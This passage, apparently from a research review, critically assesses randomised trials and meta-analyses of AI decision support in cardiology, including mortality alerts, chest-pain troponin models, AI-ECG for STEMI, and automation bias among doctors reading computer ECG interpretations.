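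Intensive care beds are also limited. If alerts got some patients a bed sooner, control patients in the same hospitals may have waited longer, which would exaggerate the benefit. But doctors may have applied what they learned from the alerts to their control patients, which would hide some of the benefit.

The result is also fragile, because fewer than ten additional deaths in the alert group would probably have made it non-significant. With death rates of 4.3% and 3.6%, a trial of this size has only about a 60% chance of reaching significance. Significant results from trials with such low power tend to overestimate the effect, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

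The outcome depended on how 39 doctors, each with about 400 patients in the trial, responded to an alert. The small number of doctors is not a serious statistical weakness, because the researchers randomised patients, but doctors elsewhere may ignore the alert or have no intensive care bed to offer. Ninety days is also too short to tell whether the alerts saved patients or delayed their deaths by a few months.

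The algorithm's developers ran the trial. Taiwan's National Defense Medical Center has licensed the algorithm to Quanta Computer, and 13 of the authors may profit from its use outside the country's military hospitals. An independent team would need to repeat the trial before other hospitals could count on a similar reduction.

### What the 31 trials measured

The most complete review of randomised trials is *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 31 trials with 1,685,717 patients, but 92% of those patients were in TRICORDER, the British stethoscope trial, where doctors used the device on very few of the people counted.

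AI significantly improved the main outcome in 22 trials (71%), but most of these outcomes measured the process of care, such as how long a scan took. In one of these 22 trials, AI shortened echocardiograms by 1.3 minutes. Only three trials used death, a new vascular event or the return of a disease as their main outcome. Follow-up was shorter than a year in 65% of the trials. Ong and colleagues rated seven trials (23%) at low risk of bias. In the others, the risk usually came from how researchers measured the outcomes and from doctors knowing which patients had AI support.

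For heart failure detection, the review combined four trials and found a risk ratio of 1.22 (confidence interval 0.70 to 2.14). Detection rose in three of the trials but not in TRICORDER. Without TRICORDER, the ratio is 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85). The review's summary table lists this second ratio beside patient numbers that include TRICORDER, so it could be mistaken for the four-trial result.

### The trials behind the 26% reduction

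The review's most striking result is a 26% reduction in major cardiovascular events with decision support based on medical images (risk ratio 0.74, interval 0.58 to 0.96). This estimate pools three trials, one of which supplied 84% of the events.

| | Patients | Events with AI | Events without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLDEN BRIDGE II | 21,603 | 320 (2.9%) | 416 (3.9%) |
| Two trials of coronary CT software | 1,615 | 59 (7.5%) | 78 (9.4%) |
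| All three | 23,218 | 379 (3.2%) | 494 (4.3%) |

*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a stroke trial that randomised 77 Chinese hospitals. In 38 of them, doctors received software that analysed brain images, classified the cause of each stroke and recommended treatments from guidelines. The outcome was a new stroke, a heart attack or death from vascular disease within three months. The patients had already had a stroke, so the trial was about preventing another event, not finding heart disease.

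The reduction lasted, with 120 further events in the software group and 160 in the control group between three and twelve months. But deaths and disability did not differ significantly at any point. Doctors in the software group delivered 91.4% of the recommended care steps, compared with 89.8% in the control group. An improvement of 1.6 percentage points seems too small to prevent a quarter of new events, unless the extra steps were the ones that mattered most or the software improved care in ways that were not measured. Zhang and colleagues note in a statement from BMJ Group that differences between hospitals and in later outpatient care might have affected the findings.

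Randomising hospitals rather than patients also made the trial's result less precise, with a confidence interval about as wide as 8,000 individually randomised patients would give. Because the software combined image analysis with treatment advice, nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from AI, and a checklist of the same guidelines might have achieved part of it.

The other two trials tested software that uses a CT scan to estimate fractional flow reserve, a measure of how much a narrowing restricts blood flow. Doctors normally measure it with a pressure wire inside the artery. *On-Site Computed Tomography-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve to Guide Management of Patients* (2023) reports the larger trial, TARGET, of 1,216 patients with stable coronary disease. The software cut the share of angiograms that found no obstruction or led to no procedure from 46.2% to 28.3%. More patients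 in the software group had a stent or bypass (49.7% against 42.8%), but symptoms and quality of life improved no more than in the other group. The hazard ratio for major events at one year was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.59 to 1.30).

*CT-derived fractional flow reserve on therapeutic management and outcomes* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the last trial, a single-centre study that contributed only about 400 patients to the pool.

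Ong and colleagues found that removing any one of the three trials made the pooled result non-significant, but their method gives such wide intervals with only two trials that almost any pair would be non-significant. GOLDEN BRIDGE II is significant by itself. The better criticism is that the 0.74 is essentially the result of one stroke trial, but people quote it as if it applied to cardiac imaging in general.

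For coronary CT software, a larger trial outside the review points to little or no effect on events. Diagnostic Imaging's *CT-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve Leads to Nearly 20 Percent Reduction of ICA* reports that the trial randomised 5,297 patients at 17 Chinese centres. With the software, fewer patients had an angiogram within 90 days (10% against 12.4% without it), but similar proportions had a major event within a year (2.9% against 2.8%). Pooling this trial with the two smaller ones gives a risk ratio of about 0.9, which is compatible with no benefit.

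Trials of similar software not described as machine learning show much the same pattern. In PRECISE, summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *Prospective Randomized Trial of the Optimal Evaluation of Cardiac Symptoms and Revascularization* (2023), selective use of the CT measurement reduced invasive angiography without increasing deaths or heart attacks at one year. In FUSION, according to AJMC's *FFRCT Helps Cut Unnecessary Heart Angiograms by 44%* (2026), it spared patients needless angiograms without changing how many had a stent or bypass. Patients in both trials benefited from having fewer invasive tests, even if they live no longer as a result.

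### A second review and its lower death rate

Another 2026 review, by Y. E. Lin and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, seems more positive. It covers 32 randomised trials and excludes software that follows fixed rules. According to EMJ's *Artificial Intelligence Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes*, decision support reduced deaths from all causes by 16% (risk ratio 0.84, interval 0.75 to 0.94).

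EMJ does not list the trials behind this figure, but the confidence intervals give some idea of their weights. A meta-analysis usually weights each trial by

weight = 1 / SE²

where SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio, which can be worked out from the width of the interval. It is about 0.058 for the pooled result and 0.088 for the Taiwanese mortality trial. If that trial is in the pool, as seems likely, it carries roughly two-fifths of the weight. The other three-fifths would have to come from trials with about 700 deaths between them and an average ratio of about 0.85. So the result probably does not depend on the Taiwanese trial alone, though that trial would still have a large influence on it.

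The two reviews reach different conclusions mainly because they pooled different outcomes. Ong and colleagues did not pool deaths, so they list the Taiwanese trial but include it in none of their combined estimates. Their figure for cardiovascular events comes mostly from stroke patients, whose death rate did not change significantly. The other review pooled deaths among patients whose doctors had decision support. Both results could be correct, but neither would show that screening for heart disease saves lives.

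They also judge the evidence differently. Ong and colleagues rate the certainty of their result for cardiovascular events as low. EMJ presents the fall in deaths as the other review's most clinically significant finding, but notes that few trials blinded participants and many had no sham AI for comparison. A sham is particularly important for alerts, because a warning can change a doctor's behaviour even if the software chose the patient at random.

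A third review, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, reached conclusions closer to Ong's. According to Aggarwal (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Cardiovascular Care*, it found that AI consistently improved speed and efficiency but had modest, uneven effects on deaths and cardiac events. Many trials were too small to detect differences in such rare outcomes.

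Some summaries are much more favourable. *From assistance to autonomy* cites a rapid review presented in 2025 in which 85% of studies reported better cardiovascular outcomes with AI. Six of the review's 13 studies were observational, and the percentage of favourable studies does not account for their size or quality. The review's stated total of 22,641 participants is probably wrong, because it is exactly the number in EAGLE alone.

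### Lives saved in a model

In July 2026 Ultromics, a maker of heart-imaging software, announced that its EchoGo Heart Failure algorithm could save 477 lives per 10,000 patients over five years. EchoGo reads echocardiograms for signs of heart failure with a preserved (normal) ejection fraction, a form that doctors often miss. *AI Could Help ID Hidden Heart Failure Nine Months Earlier* (Hodson, 2026) reports that, among patients whose diagnosis was delayed, the algorithm could have identified the condition an average of 263 days sooner.

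Those 477 survivors are an estimate. The analysts applied the algorithm to past records and modelled what might have happened if doctors had known earlier. The American Heart Association's AI Assessment Lab produced the evaluation with data from the company Dandelion Health. The association's venture fund has invested in Ultromics, though the association says the lab operates independently of the fund.

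A rough calculation suggests that the estimate is too high. According to the European Society of Cardiology, more than 40% of people with heart failure die within five years of diagnosis. Of 10,000 such patients, 4,000 would die, about 580 of them in any 263-day period if the deaths were spread evenly. To save 477 lives in the time gained, treatment would have to prevent more than 80% of those 580 deaths. The required reduction may be lower, because starting earlier could have benefits that last beyond the 263 days. But in two large trials in patients of this kind, EMPEROR-Preserved and DELIVER, a newer class of drug reduced hospital admissions for heart failure without significantly reducing deaths from all causes.

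Models of earlier diagnosis also have to account for lead time. If a patient is diagnosed in January instead of September but dies on the same day either way, survival after diagnosis is eight months longer even though the patient lives no longer. Comparing people diagnosed early with people diagnosed late can therefore make early diagnosis seem to prolong life, unless the analysts measure survival from the same starting point for everyone.

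By comparison, the Taiwanese trial observed about 70 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients ill enough to be in hospital. The two figures cover different patients and periods, but a modelled benefit nearly seven times as large needs trial evidence to support it. Paul Leeson, a founder of Ultromics, also co-wrote Ong's review, which calls for longer trials that measure clinical outcomes.

### How large a trial would have to be

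The number of patients needed depends on how often the outcome occurs and how much the model changes it:

patients per group = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Here a is the share of patients who have the event without alerts, and b is the share who have it with alerts. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

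| Trial | Events without and with alerts | Patients in the analysis | Electrocardiograms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality alerts, effect as in Taiwan | 4.3% and 3.6% | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Mortality alerts, half the effect | 4.3% and 3.95% | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| Half the effect, high-risk patients only | 23% and 19.5% | 4,300 | 43,000 |
| Weak-heart alerts, doctors respond as in EAGLE | 20% and 19.5% | 200,000 | 3.3 million |
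| Weak-heart alerts, every flagged patient scanned | 20% and 17.5% | 7,700 | 130,000 |

A sensible trial of mortality alerts would run the model on every patient but randomise only those it flags. If the true effect is half as large as in Taiwan, a reasonable guess after one small and fragile trial, about 4,300 flagged patients would be enough. They should come from dozens of hospitals with no stake in the software. Adding a third group of about 2,100 patients, whose doctors receive warnings from an ordinary early-warning score, would show whether alerts of any kind help. Testing whether the AI works better than that score would take even more patients, because the difference is likely to be smaller. The researchers should count deaths at 90 days and at one year.

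Randomising whole hospitals would keep the two groups from competing for the same intensive care beds. But it would require more patients, perhaps two or three times as many if hospitals varied as much as in GOLDEN BRIDGE II.

The last two rows of the table are for finding undiagnosed weak hearts, and the outcome is death or a hospital admission for heart failure within five years. Both are based on the assumptions that a fifth of flagged patients have such an event without alerts, and that each extra diagnosis lowers a patient's risk by ten percentage points, as in the earlier example. If doctors responded as they did in EAGLE, alerts would add five diagnoses per 100 flagged patients, and no realistic trial could detect the benefit. If every flagged patient had a scan, there might be 25 extra diagnoses per 100. The effect would then be five times as large, so a trial could detect it with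 about one twenty-fifth as many patients. The trial would still need more patients than the table shows, because doctors would eventually diagnose many of the control patients too.

National death and hospital records could make five years of follow-up affordable. FAVOR III shows that long trials of diagnostic software are possible. Its researchers randomised 3,825 patients at 26 Chinese centres to test whether software that calculates blood flow from angiography images helps doctors decide where to place stents, and the control group had a sham procedure. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Follow-Up of FAVOR III Suggests QFR-Guided PCI Improves 5-Year Outcomes* (2026), patients in the software group had fewer deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures over five years, with most of the benefit in the first two years.

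A screening trial would raise an ethical problem that FAVOR III did not, because the researchers would know which control patients the model had flagged and would have to withhold that result for years. They could defend this as long as nobody knows whether acting on the alerts helps, doctors remain free to order scans as usual, and an independent committee can stop the trial as soon as a clear benefit or harm appears.

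## Prediction models for chest pain in the emergency department

Chest pain in the emergency department is one of the most promising uses for prediction models, because doctors usually know within hours or days whether a patient had a heart attack, and they discharge or treat the patient straight away. With a screening model, researchers may have to follow patients for years to learn whether it helped them. The newer chest pain models are accurate, and in trials they have sped up treatment and spared some patients an angiogram. But the main trial of whether such a model prevents heart attacks and deaths found no difference.

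### Discharge, observe or treat at once

Chest pain accounts for about 8% of emergency visits (Hsieh, Chu and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management*). Fewer than 10% of patients whose pain suggests a heart problem have acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina). The doctor can send the patient home, keep them for more tests, or treat them at once. Sending home someone who is having a heart attack can be fatal, but keeping everyone fills the department and leads to invasive tests on people who don't need them.

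The first test is an electrocardiogram. If one part of the tracing, the ST segment, is raised, a clot has probably blocked a coronary artery completely. Doctors call this an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI). The hospital then activates its catheter laboratory, where a cardiologist opens the artery with a balloon and usually leaves a stent in place. Heart muscle dies while the artery stays blocked, so a delay of even a few minutes can increase the damage.

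Most patients have no ST elevation, and for them the decision depends mainly on troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. Guidelines set fixed cut-offs. A very low level makes a heart attack unlikely, and a level above that of 99% of healthy people counts as heart muscle injury. Troponin takes a few hours to rise, so patients who arrive early often need a second blood test.

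A raised troponin level does not prove a heart attack, because sepsis, kidney disease, heart failure and strenuous exercise can also cause it (European Society of Cardiology, 2024). To diagnose a heart attack, doctors also need to see the level change between samples and find evidence that the heart is short of oxygen, such as chest pain or a change on the electrocardiogram. They are most interested in type 1 heart attacks, in which a fatty deposit in a coronary artery ruptures, because stents and anti-clotting drugs work best for these.

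Chest pain in the emergency department suits decision support because the data are already in the computer and a clear answer leads to an established treatment. The drawback for researchers is that the experts who decide afterwards which patients had a heart attack rely heavily on troponin. A model that uses troponin is therefore partly predicting a diagnosis from a test used to make it, which raises its AUC.

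### Two early tools

Machine-learning models for this decision predate routine troponin testing. In 1991 William Baxt, an emergency physician at the University of California, San Diego, tested a small neural network on 331 patients with chest pain. It used about 20 facts from the patient's history, examination and electrocardiogram. The network detected 97% of the heart attacks and correctly ruled out a heart attack in 96% of the other patients, compared with 78% and 85% for the doctors. Only 36 patients had a heart attack, so the network detected just seven more than the doctors did, but Baxt got similar results in 1,070 patients in 1996. The doctors did not see the network's predictions in either study, so neither study tested whether they would have acted on them.

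Harry Selker and colleagues in Boston developed a simpler model, ACI-TIPI, which used logistic regression to estimate the probability of a heart attack or unstable angina from the patient's age, sex, symptoms and electrocardiogram. The electrocardiogram machine did the calculation and printed the result at the top of the tracing. In 1998 they published a trial of the model in 10,689 patients at ten American hospitals.

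The tool mainly helped patients who had neither a heart attack nor unstable angina and who saw an unsupervised junior doctor. These doctors sent 56% of such patients home when they had the printed probability and 45% when they didn't. In hospitals with large coronary care units, the share of patients without either condition who went home rose only from 49% to 52%, which could be due to chance. Doctors admitted 96% of patients with either condition to a monitored bed, with or without the tool.

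Neither tool became routine, probably for several reasons. Experienced doctors gained little from ACI-TIPI. A doctor who discharges a patient with a heart attack may face a lawsuit, while a needless admission rarely leads to a complaint, so even a low printed probability gave doctors little reason to risk a discharge. Baxt's network required many inputs and provided no reasons for its output. Both tools also predated troponin tests, which changed how doctors diagnose heart attacks.

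### Models that interpret troponin

Fixed troponin cut-offs classify very different patients the same way. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* gives the example of a troponin level 1.5 times the upper limit, which is much more likely to mean a type 1 heart attack in a young man with sudden chest pain than in an older woman with kidney disease. Machine-learning models combine the exact level with other facts about the patient.

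The myocardial-ischaemic-injury index (MI3) uses gradient boosting to combine a patient's age, sex, two troponin results and the rate of change between them into a score from 0 to 100. A score below 1.6 indicates a low probability of a heart attack, and a score of 49.7 or more indicates a high probability. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* summarises the original 2019 study of 11,011 patients. MI3 classed 69.5% of them as low probability, with a negative predictive value of 99.7%. It classed 10.6% as high probability, and 71.8% of that group had a type 1 heart attack. In *Validation of the myocardial-ischaemic-injury-index machine learning algorithm* (2022), Doudesis, Lee and colleagues tested MI3 on new patients from a Scottish trial, though their team included Martin Than, who had led the original study.

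CoDE-ACS, a later model, can give a result after a single blood test. It also uses the patient's other illnesses and the hours since symptoms began. Its score also runs from 0 to 100, with scores below 3 meaning a low probability of heart attack and scores of 61 or above a high one. According to *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, the developers trained it on 10,038 patients and tested it on 10,286 others from seven cohorts, where its AUC was 0.953. At presentation, it put 61% of patients in the low group, compared with 27% for fixed cut-offs, with similar negative predictive values. It put fewer patients in the high group (10% against 16%), and a larger share of them had a heart attack.

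Women and older people could benefit most, because fixed troponin cut-offs work least well for them. Women normally have lower troponin levels than men, so a shared cut-off can miss their heart attacks. Many older people have levels that are always slightly raised, so they get more false alarms. The CoDE-ACS paper reports that the model performed well across subgroups, but even a study this large has few missed cases to compare. About 3,600 of the test patients were women. If the overall results applied to them, about 2,200 would have had a low score, and nine of those would have had a heart attack, which is too few to show whether the model misses more heart attacks in women over 75 than in younger women.

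Hospitals also use different troponin tests, whose results are not interchangeable. MI3 was built for one type of test. *Personalized diagnosis in suspected myocardial infarction* describes ARTEMIS, a model that works with six types. Its developers checked it in 13 international cohorts with 23,411 patients, and the version that uses repeated blood tests had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.98.

### Missed heart attacks against needless stays

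Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with a suspected heart attack and have one blood test. The table applies the percentages from the CoDE-ACS study. It assumes a negative predictive value of 99.6% for both methods, the figure *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* gives for CoDE-ACS.

| Per 1,000 patients, after one blood test | Fixed cut-offs | CoDE-ACS |
|---|---|---|
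| Low probability, could go home | 270 | 610 |
| Heart attacks among them | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Uncertain, stay for more tests | 570 | 290 |
| High probability | 160 | 100 |

Compared with fixed cut-offs, CoDE-ACS could let 340 more people go home, but doctors would miss 1.4 more heart attacks, or about one for every 250 extra people sent home. Doctors would miss more because the model clears more people, although the risk to each person cleared is the same. The model is the better choice if a doctor thinks a missed heart attack does as much harm as 100 needless stays, but not if the doctor would put the figure at 500.

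The harm from a missed diagnosis is uncertain. Only 0.1% of patients with a low CoDE-ACS score died of heart disease within 30 days, but doctors had not used the score to decide whom to discharge. Many of these patients had further tests and some had treatment, which they might not have received if sent straight home. In practice, a doctor would also keep a patient with a low score in hospital if their symptoms were worrying.

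The benefit of avoiding a stay may also be smaller than it looks, because most patients in the uncertain group wait a few hours for a second blood test and do not stay overnight. A faster answer may not get them home sooner. AlphaGalileo's *Rapid testing for heart attacks* (2026) reports PRESC1SE-MI, a trial without machine learning in which 20 hospitals in 11 countries switched from repeating the troponin test after three hours to repeating it after one. Across 67,624 visits, the faster schedule was as safe as the slower one, but the median stay was 309 minutes with both. Jasper Boeddinghaus, one of the trial's leaders, suggested that waits for specialists, paperwork and beds matter more than the timing of the test. A model that removes the second test might save more time, but patients would still have these other waits.

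### RAPIDx AI

The RAPIDx AI trial, held in South Australia in 2023, was the largest test of whether a troponin model improves outcomes. Researchers randomised 12 emergency departments, half of them rural, and gave six of them software that estimated whether a raised troponin level meant a type 1 heart attack, another kind of heart attack, or a different injury. The software also estimated the patient's future risk and recommended treatment. Its developers trained the models on records from six city hospitals and tested them on records from 26 hospitals in the same state (*Machine-Learning for Phenotyping and Prognostication of Myocardial Infarction and Injury*).

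The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with a raised troponin level and a suspected heart problem. Within six months, 26.0% of patients in the AI hospitals and 26.4% in the other hospitals died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or made an unplanned return to hospital with heart trouble. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.14).

Treatment did change. Among patients whom the software classified as not having a type 1 heart attack, 5.2% had an angiogram in the AI hospitals and 9.4% in the other hospitals. Among those it classified as having one, 82% received a statin in the AI hospitals and 68% in the others. The software also seems to have been safe, since 0.86% of the patients whom doctors sent straight home in the AI hospitals died or had a heart attack within 30 days, compared with 1.1% in the others.

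Kristina Lambrakis, the trial's lead author, told the European Society of Cardiology that outcomes would probably improve only if doctors used the software's advice more and hospitals built it into their routines. Low use may be part of the explanation, but the changes in treatment were also too small to affect the main result. The 14-percentage-point rise in statin use meant about 42 more patients took the drugs. If a quarter of them would otherwise have had an event within six months, and statins prevented a quarter of those events, the drugs would have prevented about three events. The AI group had 408. The software also classified four-fifths of patients as not having a type 1 heart attack, and for them a correct diagnosis mainly avoids unnecessary treatment.

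Some secondary results look better. Medicom's *Can AI augmented chest pain assessment improve cardiovascular outcomes* (2024) reports a hazard ratio of 0.81 (0.66 to 0.99) for cardiovascular death or heart attack after excluding 165 patients with STEMI. This exploratory analysis used a narrower outcome, and its result only just reached significance.

Among all 14,131 people who had a troponin test, events were also slightly less common in the AI hospitals (9.4% vs. 10.4% in the other hospitals). But the difference came almost entirely from people outside the main analysis, who had normal troponin levels or no suspected heart problem. About 4.8% of these people had an event in the AI hospitals and 6.1% in the others. The software was less useful for most of them, so the gap may reflect differences between the two sets of six hospitals.

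Gale (2025), in *Effectiveness of the GRACE risk score*, found a similar result when analysing a trial of an older kind of tool, a conventional formula for patients with a suspected heart attack without ST elevation. The formula increased recommended care more in patients with raised troponin than in the rest, but neither group had significantly fewer events over two years. Better predictions may add little when most hospitals already provide the most important treatments.

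### Blocked arteries without ST elevation

Some patients with a completely blocked artery have no ST elevation. *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* reports that the standard ST-elevation criteria have a specificity above 95% but a sensitivity just above 40%. Guidelines generally recommend an angiogram within 24 hours for patients whose heart attacks do not meet these criteria. But according to *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, between a quarter and a third of them have a blocked artery, and those who do often wait longer for treatment and are more likely to die than those without a blockage.

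AI-ECG models for chest pain learn from tracings paired with angiograms. In an early project, Al-Zaiti and colleagues used tracings from 4,026 patients with chest pain. Their model detected blocked arteries with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.79 for clinicians. The gap narrowed at two outside sites, where the model's AUC was 0.87 and the clinicians' was 0.80.

An electrocardiogram cannot replace the blood test, though. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* describes a multicentre study in which a model used only the first electrocardiogram to detect any kind of heart attack. Its AUC was 0.878, well below those of the troponin models.

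The best-known commercial model is Queen of Hearts, made by Powerful Medical. *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (Andrade and colleagues, 2026), a Portuguese study, found a sensitivity of only 58.9% and an accuracy of 63.3%. The model did much worse than in an earlier study, but it was about as good as experienced cardiologists and detected more blocked arteries than the standard criteria.

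### Faster treatment in Taiwan

The ARISE trial tested whether AI-ECG speeds up STEMI treatment. Researchers at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei assigned 43,234 emergency and ward patients to AI-ECG or usual care according to the date. In the AI-ECG group, software read each tracing and alerted doctors to a likely STEMI. Links Medicus' *AI-ECG Shows Potential to Reduce Door-to-Balloon Time and Cardiac Deaths* (2024) reports that the median time from arrival in the emergency department to opening the artery was 82 minutes with AI-ECG and 96 minutes with usual care. American guidelines aim for 90 minutes or less, so the median met the target only with AI-ECG.

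Few patients could benefit, since only 145, or about one in 300, had STEMI, according to The Hospitalist. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence assisted electrocardiogram interpretation improves door to balloon time* reports no significant difference between the groups in ejection fraction, peak troponin level or length of stay. A 14-minute gain in so few people would be hard to detect in any of these measures.

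The trial's abstract gives an odds ratio of 1.02 for death from any cause (P = 0.568). An estimate this precise must cover all the patients, very few of whom had a STEMI, so it is almost no evidence of whether faster treatment saved lives. The result also comes from a single hospital whose researchers developed the software. A hospital that already opens arteries within an hour would probably save less time.

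### False activations of the catheter laboratory

A false STEMI alarm calls in a team, often at night, and may put a patient through an unnecessary invasive procedure. Powerful Medical announced in *PMcardio reports positive RCT results and late breaking clinical science* (October 2025) that the Queen of Hearts model could cut false activations from 42% to 8%. The study covered 1,032 patients at three American centres, of whom 601 had a true STEMI. The model detected 92% of these on the first ECG, compared with 71% for standard triage.

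All 1,032 patients had already triggered an activation, which biases the comparison with doctors in the model's favor. Every patient without a STEMI counted as a human error by definition, but the study did not count the false alarms the model would raise in patients for whom doctors had correctly decided against activation. The same selection affects *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, a 2026 study of 2,523 activations in an American registry.

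The table shows what would have happened if staff had cancelled every activation that the model classified as negative. For the first study, it assumes that the 8%, like the 42%, is a share of all activations.

| | Three centres | Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who needed the laboratory | 601 | 2,076 |
| Wrongly cancelled | 48 | 129 |
| Patients who did not | 431 | 133 |
| Rightly cancelled | about 350 | 106 |

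At the three centres, staff would have avoided about seven false activations for each patient whose treatment they delayed. In the registry, they would have delayed treatment more often than they avoided a false activation. (The registry column leaves out 314 people who had a heart attack but no artery that clearly caused it.) The model performed similarly in both studies, but the share of activations that were false differed from the start, partly because the studies defined false activations differently. A hospital with few false activations should therefore not use the model to cancel activations.

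Even specialists who cancel a STEMI alert can miss a blocked artery that needs urgent treatment, according to *Acute coronary occlusion among cancelled STEMI alerts*. It would be safer to use a positive model result to speed up an activation, and to have a cardiologist review the tracing whenever the model disagrees with the emergency doctor. Powerful Medical announced that the US regulator authorised Queen of Hearts in September 2026 to detect heart attacks that need urgent review.

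### What would settle the value of these tools

For troponin models, researchers should randomise hospitals to use the score or their current cut-offs, with the same discharge rules in both groups. The trial should measure how long patients stay, how many return, and how many of those discharged die or have a heart attack within 30 days. If about 1% of discharged patients normally die or have a heart attack in that time, as in RAPIDx AI, the trial would need about 39,000 discharged patients in each group to rule out a rise of 0.2 percentage points, and more to allow for differences between hospitals. PRESC1SE-MI shows that emergency departments can run a trial on nearly this scale. Researchers should also report deaths and heart attacks after discharge separately for women, men and people over 75.

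The AI-ECG trials need to include the patients the standard criteria miss. One registered trial, whose entry Syfrah reproduces, will randomise people with a suspected heart attack but no clear ST elevation. It will test whether AI leads to earlier treatment and less heart damage, measured by peak troponin.

DIFOCCULT-3, a Turkish trial of 6,000 patients at 18 centres, measures deaths and returns to hospital over one year. Powerful Medical reported in 2025 that patients in the AI group were treated up to five hours sooner and had better short-term outcomes. It expected the survival results in 2026. But according to *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (2026), the approach under test combines AI with clinical judgement, subtle changes on the electrocardiogram, blood tests and heart imaging. To isolate the software's contribution, a further trial would have to train doctors in both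 groups to recognise the same subtle changes and show the model's results to only one group. It should run the model silently in the other group and count every false activation, including those that doctors would not have made without the model.

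## How doctors perform when a model's answer is in front of them

Most of the tools described so far leave the decision to a doctor, so their value depends partly on how doctors use the output. In experiments, doctors became more accurate when the computer's reading was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations of a model's output have done little to help doctors notice its errors. The most encouraging results come from software that drafts measurements a cardiologist can check on screen, and from a language model that helped general cardiologists with cases outside their specialty.

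### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

A study can compare any two of these three: doctors alone, the model alone, and doctors who see the model's answer. The conclusion can depend on which two are compared. In the EchoNext test, seeing the model's score made cardiologists more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the model alone.

A hospital considering a model for its doctors needs to know how well they perform with and without it. Even a model that is less accurate than the doctors can help if it detects disease they miss. Comparing doctors who use the model with the model alone shows how much of its information they fail to use. In a clinic, though, a doctor who overrules the model may have information about the patient that the model lacks.

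Bayes' theorem shows how much a model's result should change a doctor's estimate. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a weak heart, and the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 86%. A positive result should raise the estimate to 61%, and a negative one should lower it to 4%. A doctor who stays at 20% after a positive result is giving the model too little weight, while one who jumps to 95% is giving it too much. The change should be smaller if the doctor's first estimate already took into account the same feature of the tracing that the model used.

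### Cardiologists against a computer in 1992

*Computer probability estimates of angiographic coronary artery disease* (Detrano, Bobbio and colleagues, 1992) was an early comparison of an algorithm's estimates with those of cardiologists who performed angiograms. Robert Detrano's group, which had also collected the Cleveland data, built the algorithm to estimate the chance of any significant narrowing and of the most dangerous patterns of disease.

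The algorithm did at least as well as cardiologists judging patients they knew and had already decided to send for angiography. The cardiologists were more accurate when they worked from tables of objective data without knowing who the patients were.

Detrano and colleagues suggest two biases that may explain why doctors did better when they knew less. A doctor who has ordered an invasive test has already decided that the patient probably needs it, and people tend to overestimate the chance of something they would hate to miss. The researchers recommended getting a second estimate from a computer or from a cardiologist not involved in the patient's care.

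The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it still shows that how well a computer compares with doctors in a study can depend on whether the doctors are judging their own patients or a stranger's test results. It compared the computer's estimates with ones the cardiologists made separately, so it did not test what cardiologists would do after seeing the computer's figure.

### When the printed reading is wrong

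For decades, many electrocardiogram machines have printed a suggested diagnosis on the tracing. In 2003 Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti tested how this affected 30 trainee hospital doctors. When the printed reading was correct, it raised the trainees' accuracy from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. But trainees who saw a wrong reading agreed with it 68% of the time, while those who hadn't seen it made the same mistake only 35% of the time. The printout therefore accounted for about half of these errors.

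On these figures, printed readings would improve average accuracy if more than about 36% of them were correct. Because this threshold is low, a tool can mislead doctors regularly and still improve their accuracy overall. But average accuracy gives the same weight to a missed heart attack as to a trivial error.

Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed 9,000 electrocardiogram readings by fellows (doctors training in a specialty). A third of the tracings came with no computer diagnosis, a third with one and a third with several. Half of the single diagnoses were wrong. When the fellows saw a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell by 43% for cardiology fellows and by 59% for the others.

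The abstract does not make clear whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. If a cardiology fellow normally read 80% of the tracings correctly, a wrong diagnosis from the machine would reduce that to 37% if they are percentage points, or 45% if they are shares. Either drop is far larger than the one in the 2003 experiment. Training in cardiology gave some protection, but far too little to make a doctor a reliable check on the machine.

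Doctors also can't rely on their confidence to tell them whether a diagnosis is right. Bond and colleagues found that a wrong computer diagnosis weakened the link between a reader's confidence and accuracy. An earlier paper on readings by cardiology and non-cardiology fellows, *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), reported that this link was weak to begin with.

A wrong computer reading can affect treatment without changing how a doctor reads the tracing. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 trainees read the same electrocardiogram and chose a treatment. Some copies carried a false computer diagnosis of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The two groups interpreted the tracing similarly, but 30% of those shown the false diagnosis recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with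 10% of the others. Even among trainees who concluded that the tracing showed ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%, perhaps because the printout made the first group surer of their own reading. A study that measured only reading accuracy would have missed this effect, though its size is uncertain because the experiment used only one tracing.

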